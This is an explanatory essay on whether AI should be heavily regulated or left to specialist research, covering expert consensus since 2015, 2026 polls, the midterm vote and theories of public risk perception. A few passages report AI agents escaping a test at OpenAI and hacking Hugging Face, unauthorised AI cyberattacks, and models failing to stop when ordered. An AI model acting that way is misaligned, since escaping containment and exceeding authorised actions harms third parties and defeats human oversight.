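# Public concern about AI: heavy regulation or trust in specialist research?

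## What is the disagreement about, and how did it begin?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed a human mind, such as writing programs, holding a conversation or planning the steps towards a goal. Many people expect great benefits from it and many fear great harm, so governments have to decide how tightly to control the companies that build it. One broad approach is binding law, which legislators write and public officials enforce. The other leaves most of the work of managing the danger to the people who know the technology best: technical researchers, the companies that employ many of them, and the donors who pay for work on safety.

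At the end of 2026, members of the United States Congress face an awkward choice between regulating AI heavily and trusting specialist research. The Democrats won Congress in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In one exit poll, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems) a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined fear of AI with anger about electricity bills, so legislators can tell from the result that voters care, but can learn very little about which law they want. The proposals range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and few legislators can check the technical claims behind them. According to News From The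 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), in the last weeks before the election Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

The advice is divided. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the threat of a veto as an opening for light rules that meet the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. For now, there is mostly a promise at the federal level. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats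 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### What "regulation" and "specialists" can mean

The disagreement is about two kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass death, damage of roughly a billion dollars or more, or loss of human control, though each law sets its own threshold. Present harms are those that AI already causes, or that people credibly say it causes, such as discrimination, fraud, harm to children and lost jobs.

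"Regulation" can mean anything from disclosure requirements to a ban. Disclosure rules, at the light end, require a company to tell officials or the public how it tests its systems and what has gone wrong. A third-party audit goes further, because a body that the developer does not control checks its safety practice. Both are process rules, which govern how a developer works through duties to document, test, report or submit to audit. Substantive rules govern what a developer may build or release. Under an approval rule, a regulator can refuse a finished system, as drug regulators can refuse a new medicine. Under a moratorium, nobody may build a whole class of systems. "Heavy regulation" means binding substantive rules: approval before release, power to halt a model, or a moratorium. An advocate of compulsory audits, such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute that Associated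 Press quotes, therefore wants regulation but not necessarily heavy regulation.

Rules against catastrophic risk usually apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators tend to define these companies by the computing power they use and their annual revenue. The standard worry about such laws is that they will be premature, made before legislators know enough to target them well, and so miss the danger or block something harmless. A sunset clause limits that damage by ending a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Americans also argue about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a weak federal statute can override a stronger state one.

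People who would leave the matter to specialists have different specialists in mind. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and measurable, done in companies, universities, non-profits and state institutes. Academics have no product to sell, though they may lack access to the newest models. Company staff see the models first, but the company pays their salaries. Trusting the company itself means relying on self-regulation, the limits that companies set for themselves and can change without breaking the law. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* records that Britain and the United States both created state AI safety institutes around 2023. Their staff are both specialists and public servants. Philanthropic safety funders are foundations or wealthy donors that pay for safety research or for advocacy about AI risk, and trusting them mostly means trusting their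 choice of what to fund.

Those who want heavy regulation and those who would trust specialist research disagree mainly about who should make the final decision when a safety finding conflicts with a company's plans. A voluntary accord leaves that decision to the company, while an approval regime gives it to an official. Law and expertise can still work together, since a statute that compels an audit is useless without auditors who understand the systems.

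### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about AI law usually disagree about several questions at once, namely how large the danger is, who should judge it, when to act and which harms come first. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

People's views on how dangerous AI is don't determine whether they want strict regulation. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. A legislator who believes him might want a moratorium, or she might fund safety research instead because she fears a national ban would shift the work to less careful developers abroad. A business owner who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense may still want strict laws now because lending software discriminates against his customers.

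Who should judge is partly a matter of knowledge and partly one of legitimacy. Engineers know far more than senators about how a model fails. How much risk a population ought to bear is not an engineering question, though, and engineers have no special claim to answer it. It also matters who gets into the room. In 2023 the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", and Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that technology executives had extraordinary access there while neither press nor public could assess their claims. (The two had objected to the format at the time, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the forums were indeed closed.)

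When to regulate AI depends on which mistakes can be undone. If harm arrives gradually, a legislature can learn from it and write a better law later, but a law passed after an irreparable failure comes too late to help. Bad laws can also be hard to undo, so the same uncertainty leads some people to want regulation soon and others to want to wait.

The debate over which AI harms to address first is a contest for attention. Present harms have victims who can testify at a hearing. Catastrophic risk concerns events that have not happened yet, so people who warn about it rely on forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses.

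### The agreement of 2015

In 2015, hardly anyone studying the risks of advanced AI was asking for laws to regulate it. The field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published that year, listed a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and put the annual budgets of two of the main research centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each.

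In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. He was responding to a series of articles claiming that outsiders such as Musk and Stephen Hawking worried about superintelligence but the people who built AI did not. Alexander listed prominent researchers who did worry, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. He then compared their practical advice with the sceptics' and found almost no difference. Both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the early parts of the problem, and both thought that panic and bans on research would be foolish. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and was perhaps the most vocal sceptic, agreed that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for precautions and guidelines.

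Krakovna (2015) quoted the comparison in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In her reading, researchers agree that hype is bad and that research into potential risks is good.

Alexander chose the researchers on his list because they were worried, so it doesn't show how common their view was. He also granted that the camps seriously disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought they could deal with the problem when it arose. Others feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so abruptly that only work done beforehand would help. Speakers in a debate at a machine learning conference that December were divided in much the same way. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worry about human-level AI to worry about travel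 to Alpha Centauri, but he was glad that other people studied the ethics. Legg wanted people to work on the problem before anyone needed the answers. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start safety work and hardly at all about whether to do it.

This was easy to agree on because a few research posts didn't require anyone to give up a product or a profit, and a consensus against bans left the options between disclosure and a moratorium largely undiscussed.

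### Stanford's panel and the case against a general AI law

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years, addressed regulation more fully in September 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), its seventeen panellists saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one field to another. The Food and Drug Administration already regulated diagnostic devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulated drones. The panel wanted to continue this approach, with rules suited to each industry.

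The AI100 panel did not oppose rules as such. It relied on a comparison of privacy law in several countries. In Spain and France, where the law was strict and detailed, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, the law set vaguer goals but imposed tough transparency duties and was actually enforced, and companies hired professional staff and treated privacy as their own responsibility. This comparison supports strongly enforced rules about process. AI100 also recommended technical expertise at every level of government, because an official without it may refuse a promising product or approve a dangerous one on the industry's word. The panel also asked for fewer legal obstacles to outside researchers who examine AI systems and more money to study AI's effects on society.

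Much of the case against a general law rested on the state of AI in 2016, when systems did narrow jobs and the panellists saw no "general purpose" AI in any approach they considered. A single model can now write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks online, and a regulator for one industry has no obvious authority over the model itself. It is also easier to define what a law covers, since a statute can identify frontier developers by computing power and revenue without defining intelligence. The panel's other reason remains more convincing, because a hiring tool and a surgical robot still go wrong in different ways, and one rule for both would probably fit neither.

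### Asilomar, Musk and the governors

Researchers meanwhile tried to agree on standards of their own. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered academics and company scientists at Asilomar in California. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a proposal went into the final list only if 90 percent of the scientists there agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 that passed. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, planning for catastrophic risks should match their expected impact, and systems that can improve or copy themselves should be under "strict safety and control measures". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. They include no regulator or penalty and leave open who would apply the strict measures, which is unsurprising given the 90 percent threshold.

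Musk, who had also signed, went further in July when he spoke to the governors of the American states. He said that regulation normally follows a pattern in which bad things happen, the public protests, and an agency is set up years later. He argued that society could live with that for cars, aircraft and drugs because their failures hurt some people but never threatened civilisation, whereas with AI a reaction would come too late. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he also argues that a company which slows down alone will lose to its rivals, so a regulator has to slow all of them together.

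How much regulation Musk wanted is less clear than the headlines suggested. At one point he described regulators making every company pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to go on, which comes close to requiring approval before release. At another he said the new agency should first gain "insight into the status of AI activity", then make rules once it understood the situation. Weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call, he settled on the milder version, saying that insight is different from oversight and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. Korosec (2017) printed these remarks in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*.

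Many prominent researchers were unimpressed. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who had sat on the Stanford panel, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the people who issue such warnings don't work in AI themselves, as Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported. That is a point about Musk's credentials and leaves his argument about competition untouched. The replies in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* are more useful, because the critics disagreed with one another:

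- Oren Etzioni, another member of the Stanford panel, wanted no new regulator. He asked for better public information and for research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems.
- Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought the existential worry legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years off or more, and he feared that restrictions would cost the United States its race with China.
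- Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, expected researchers to have safeguards for superintelligence ready in time. He nevertheless wanted government to start regulating at once, beginning with biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the companies' hold on personal data, and he doubted that the companies could police themselves.

Walsh trusted specialists to deal with the distant danger but wanted laws to deal with the present ones, so he does not clearly belong to either the camp for regulation or the camp for research.

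Musk's side of the argument replied on 27 July. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) complained that reporters had dwelt on extinction and overlooked the modest first step. They wrote that principles were not enough unless people put them into practice. Their central claim was that the dangers of AI threaten everybody, so dealing with them "can't be left to a small group of researchers". But they asked only that officials learn how AI could affect their constituents and how safety research might help, to prepare for sensible regulation later. The Stanford panel had recommended something very similar a year before. Neither group explained how officials would know when they had learned enough to start writing rules.

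The early agreement depended on the danger staying far away, but the danger drew closer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and its competitors rushed to match it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its website had earlier carried Krakovna's report that nobody sensible wanted bans. That October the Institute joined a call for licensing, and in 2025 it asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. By 2026 AI models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Russell, the first name on Alexander's list, now compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, in the Associated Press story about the new Congress carried by WPXI. Musk also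 gave an early warning, telling the governors in 2017 that a reaction would come too late, but he takes a different position from Russell and was among the executives who signed the voluntary accord in September.

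## What does the public fear, and should its fear shape the law?

Until ChatGPT arrived, researchers and executives argued about AI law mostly among themselves. By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking the public similar questions, and recent events had given them reason to. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September several AI executives called for slower development. An election was also due on 3 November.

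### Five polls before the election

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to aim to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China.

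Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55% thought a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. About a third were unsure or gave no answer, which is a reason for caution about other polls in which almost everybody has an opinion. Asked to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

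YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States needed AI to compete, and some hoped it would lead to new medical treatments. Most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China does, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

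Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults on 24–27 September about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The university's own release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 86% supported the requirement and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The 30% is not directly comparable with CBS's "very few", because halting powerful systems until someone has checked them is a much smaller step than ending AI.

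The fifth poll, from early October, came from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Republicans (61%) and even of people who said they loved the technology (57%) wanted more regulation.

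### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Navigator also asked a question that bears directly on the choice between law and specialists. Respondents could pick up to three bodies that they most trusted to regulate AI:

- 48% picked independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry.
- 33% picked a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration.
- 21% picked AI companies.
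- 21% picked an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations.
- 17% trusted none of the people and institutions on the list.

An advocate of specialist research could claim this as a victory, but I think the claim would be mostly wrong.

The question was about who should *regulate* AI, so people who picked independent experts were not rejecting rules, and two thirds of the same sample wanted more rules. The term "independent experts" also excludes the company researchers who see the newest models first. Independent experts can regulate only if a statute gives them authority or the companies agree to obey them, so this answer comes closest to a compulsory third-party audit. It was the most popular answer, but more than half of the respondents left it out of their three picks.

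The answers depend heavily on the options offered. Fox News's pollsters put a similar question to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 but did not offer independent experts as an option. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%, according to Fox News's *Voters say go slow on AI development*. This is roughly a three-way tie, given the three-point margin of error. Only a third of Navigator's respondents picked a new federal agency, but battleground voters overwhelmingly supported one when pollsters asked about it directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

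Independent experts probably lead partly because people distrust the alternatives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. In a Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. About four in ten Americans trust neither political party on AI, the Los Angeles Times reported, and only about half of Republicans and Democrats think their own party would handle it better.

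Older figures suggest that people in other countries also want AI regulated but doubt that their governments can do it. In a 17-country study that the accounting firm KPMG published in early 2023, 71% of people thought AI regulation necessary. Confidence that the government could do the job varied much more by country, from 45% in Britain, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States to 60% in Singapore, 70% in India and 86% in China, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). (People in China may be less free to tell a pollster that they doubt their government.) The study predates most of what now alarms people about AI, so it shows only that this combination of views is neither new nor limited to the United States.

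### What a legislator can't learn from the polls

Many voters care about AI, but most rank other issues higher. Only 21% of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh of sixteen issues, far behind the economy at 84%. A legislator who ignores AI may therefore lose fewer votes than one would expect from the 86% support for safety standards.

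People also fear different things about AI. When Navigator Research asked for people's top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% the effect on society, such as fake content and students who fail to learn. The first category covered scams and cyberattacks as well as AI threatening humanity, so not all of that 44% necessarily fear catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who must choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control lean towards economic disruption as the greater concern. A law against dangerous models would do little for people who fear losing their jobs.

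Some poll sponsors have a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and the main finding of its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), was that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, including no regulation and a ban. Fox News has no such cause to promote, but its May poll found similar concern. In that poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Sponsorship therefore doesn't explain the general result, but it may affect which policies people get to choose from.

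A bigger difficulty is that people say yes to almost every safety measure pollsters describe. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests and 89% supported independent review before release, which are both process rules. But 80% also supported federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk, which is heavy regulation. Respondents didn't have to say how large the risk must be, who would find it, or what they would give up in return. Support was lower for a pause in development. In a mid-September poll of 2,064 adults by Public First for Politico, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

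So the polls are good evidence against having no rules and fairly good evidence that most people would accept some delay for safety, but they are poor evidence for any particular bill.

### The November vote

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters gave heavy weight to AI and data centres, with 23% answering "crucial" and 33% "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They describe this question as being about data centres alone, while other reports mention AI as well. They also report that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

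The 56% figure is less impressive because voters could name many major factors. In the CBS exit poll, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. Asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Over half also called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

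It also isn't clear that people who oppose data centres are thinking about AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports its writers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres near them. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% of the answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. By the article's count, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures against data centres in November. But 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some only required approval or changed zoning, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out.

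In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and their co-authors read the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy, but say it is still unclear what form the effort will take. The clearest instruction from voters was about buildings.

### The case for insulating experts from public fear

Lawyers and psychologists were arguing about public fear long before AI became an election issue. Their examples were toxic waste, pesticides and nuclear power.

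Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who soon afterwards joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm makes regulation worse. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a waste site in New Hampshire, in a swamp where no children played. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and the parties were fighting over whether to spend about $9 million more to raise that to 245 days.

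Breyer attributed such cases to a feedback loop. People overestimate dangers they have heard a lot about, and Congress responds with strict, detailed statutes. Agencies have to apply those statutes with little evidence, so they adopt the most cautious assumptions available, and their alarming estimates frighten people further. Regulators end up spending fortunes on the last tenth of a small risk while neglecting larger ones. Breyer proposed a small corps of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress. They would have some protection from political pressure, and they would compare risks across the government and move resources to the larger ones.

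In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described how public alarm starts. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When somebody publicises a danger, others who know little about it take that person's worry as evidence and repeat it, while some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. Each repetition brings the danger to mind more easily, so more people believe in it. Activists and politicians can start such a cascade deliberately, and it can lead towards panic or complacency.

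In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein added that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome often ignore how likely it is. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is reasonable. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%. If people think about AI the way those participants thought about shocks, a tiny chance of extinction will generate nearly as much demand for regulation as a large one.

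### The case for listening to the public

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years asking people to rate hazards, and he thought their answers contained good sense as well as error. In one study, which he summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year quite closely. Lay people also considered whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had any control over it, and whether its burdens fell fairly. They gave nuclear power a low estimate of deaths for an ordinary year, so miscounting deaths doesn't fully explain their ranking.

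Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, extended this argument with Slovic and two other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's work. They argued that people accept or reject evidence about a danger partly according to how they think society should be organised. People who prize individual enterprise tend to doubt environmental risks, since accepting them would justify limits on business, while egalitarians who distrust concentrated wealth tend to believe in those risks. In their view, a dispute about nuclear power is also about what kind of society to live in. Experts who overrule the public as irrational are therefore deciding that question too, without admitting it, and their training gives them no authority to do so.

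Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that much fear comes from ordinary mental shortcuts and has little to do with anyone's worldview. He thought a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. That is a fair reply, and it shows that the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Neither side wants Congress to legislate on false beliefs or technicians to choose a nation's goals. They disagree about how much of a given fear reflects values and how much reflects factual mistakes.

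### Errors and values in the fear of AI

Most public worry about AI combines a forecast with a complaint about powerlessness. In the Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times carried, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also said there was nothing he could do to control it. Events could prove his forecast wrong, but a better forecast wouldn't answer his complaint, which is of the kind Slovic found in people's ratings of other hazards.

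The polls give mixed support to the theory of cascades. If the hacking in July had created the fear of AI, the share of people who think AI is moving too fast should have jumped afterward. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in the autumn. (Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did, which could hide a modest change.) Earlier polls had also found fear of AI. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac in May 2023 that AI would threaten humanity. In July 2023, 72% of voters in the survey Axios published wanted to slow AI down.

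People did want politicians to give AI more attention in 2026. The share of Navigator Research's respondents who put it among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That looks much more like a cascade, but one that raised the priority of an existing worry. Kuran and Sunstein could fairly object that the 2023 polls also followed a burst of publicity, after ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause. The worry itself could therefore have begun in a cascade, and it could be mistaken even though it has held steady for three years.

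The availability heuristic doesn't predict very well which danger people fear most. The vivid event of the summer was an attack that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering it. Yet in a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33% about autonomous agents.

The public also doesn't seem to think that any chance of extinction justifies a ban. In Politico's poll, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, as The Blaze reported. Together, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk and didn't ask for a pause. They may be weighing the benefits, or they may not take their own answer seriously. The 17% are the most likely to be wrong about the facts, since near-certainty goes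 well beyond what most worried specialists claim. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic who is among the more alarmed, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times.

Other factual claims are easier to check. One person told the survey researchers in Talking Points Memo that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre opened, and old bills would show whether that is true and whether the data centre was the cause. People's confidence doesn't show whether such claims are true. After she and her colleagues surveyed 5,154 adults in the summer, Katherine Ognyanova concluded in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*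 (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 adults, likewise calls the public's knowledge of AI broad but not deep.

Breyer's warning about agendas applies better than his warning about exaggeration. One flaw he saw in risk regulation was that officials choose targets almost at random, because they chase whatever has caught the public's attention. Data centres are large and noisy, and local voters can block them, whereas a model's weaknesses are invisible and no town has power over them. A county's moratorium on data centres may be a reasonable decision about land and water, but it does almost nothing for safety because the company can train the same model somewhere else.

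Technical expertise alone can't settle the value judgments. In the Quinnipiac poll, according to Claims Journal, 81% said that safety should come before innovation, while 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. A person can want both, but somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. An engineer can estimate how long a safety test would delay a model, and an intelligence analyst can estimate what China would do with the time, but neither estimate shows whether the delay is justified. Similarly, some people would want to keep AI under human control even if an AI system made better decisions than they do, and they wouldn't be making an error.

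Kahan's theory of cultural conflict fits AI less well so far. In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents on both the left and the right thought extinction almost certain, and CBS News found that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. But about three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and in the Pew Research Center survey 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. Democrats have now won an election partly by campaigning against data centres, and Trump has taken the other side. If views on AI become a sign of party loyalty, as views on climate change did, people will find it harder to agree even on the facts.

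### When the experts are worried too

Breyer, Kuran and Sunstein mostly wrote about dangers that frightened the public more than the experts. In 2023 AI looked like another such case. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that the July survey seemed to show elite and popular opinion diverging, with ordinary people much more cautious. At the time Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was telling Americans to cheer on his company's success. By September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk had moved towards the public's view and agreed that the industry should pace itself. Public opinion had hardly changed, with 72% for slowing down in 2023 and 77% for slowing or stopping in 2026, though the questions differed.

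Specialists don't share all of the public's fears. In Pew's 2025 comparison, they were far more hopeful than other Americans about AI's effect on the country, though about as likely to worry that government regulation would be too lax. But pointing to calm experts is no longer enough to dismiss the public's concern about catastrophic risk.

This weakens the use of Breyer's argument against AI law. If Congress set up his corps of civil servants and staffed it with people who take catastrophic risk seriously, they might well regulate frontier developers more strictly than Congress would. His proposal also doesn't support self-regulation, because he wanted the experts inside the government, with legal authority and no product to sell. A company that cites him in favour of a voluntary accord leaves out those conditions.

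The public's fear and the experts' fear are not two independent pieces of evidence, though. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times, so some of them were probably repeating what the experts had told them. Experts can also influence one another, and their interests may affect their judgement. Slovic and his colleagues found that toxicologists employed by industry judged chemicals to be safer than other toxicologists did. In AI, such interests may lead experts to overstate danger as well as understate it, because a warning about future systems can make a company's technology seem impressive or draw attention away from its current products. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came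 with a qualifier that excluded everything it was already selling.

The facts about AI are also less settled than the facts about a polluted swamp. To accuse someone of neglecting a probability, you need a rough idea of what it is, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Slovic's account of accidents as signals may be more useful. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the industry, because people took it as a sign that engineers didn't understand the technology as well as they had claimed. The attack on Hugging Face could deserve a similar reaction if the failure is likely to recur in more capable systems, but not if it was peculiar to one badly contained test. Specialists are much better placed than voters to find out which is true.

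Public fear should shape some parts of an AI law more than others. It gives legislators good reason to take up the subject, accept some delay in return for safety, and keep the final decision away from companies that three quarters of the public distrust, but it is a poor reason to choose one test over another or to restrict data centers when people are worried about models. The hardest provisions require both a technical measurement and a judgment about acceptable risk. An evaluator can measure how often a model fails to stop when ordered to, but whether one failure in ten thousand attempts is acceptable depends on how much danger people are willing to live with. If Congress lets the evaluator block a model without specifying an acceptable failure rate, it leaves that judgment to the evaluator too.

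## What do AI specialists themselves ask for?

A legislature could try to avoid such judgments by passing the rules AI specialists ask for. In 2016 it would have passed very little, because the Stanford panel advised against any general AI law. In 2026 it would get several incompatible answers, most of them involving some binding law. Surveys of specialists mostly measure how worried they are, while the detailed proposals come from the much smaller number who felt strongly enough to write or sign something.

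### What researchers tell pollsters

In the summer and autumn of 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and speakers at recent AI conferences. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56% of the public. Yet *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence's Future, Pew Study Finds* (BABL AI) reports that around six in ten in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, which suggests that many people who like AI also want more regulation.

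Pew's question doesn't show which laws the experts want. Someone who wants stricter privacy rules and someone who wants a moratorium could both have said the government might not go far enough. The experts also answered before Trump returned to office, so they weren't judging his administration. And 53% of them had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so many of them must want more rules from a government they expect to regulate badly.

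AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents' median estimate was a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures.

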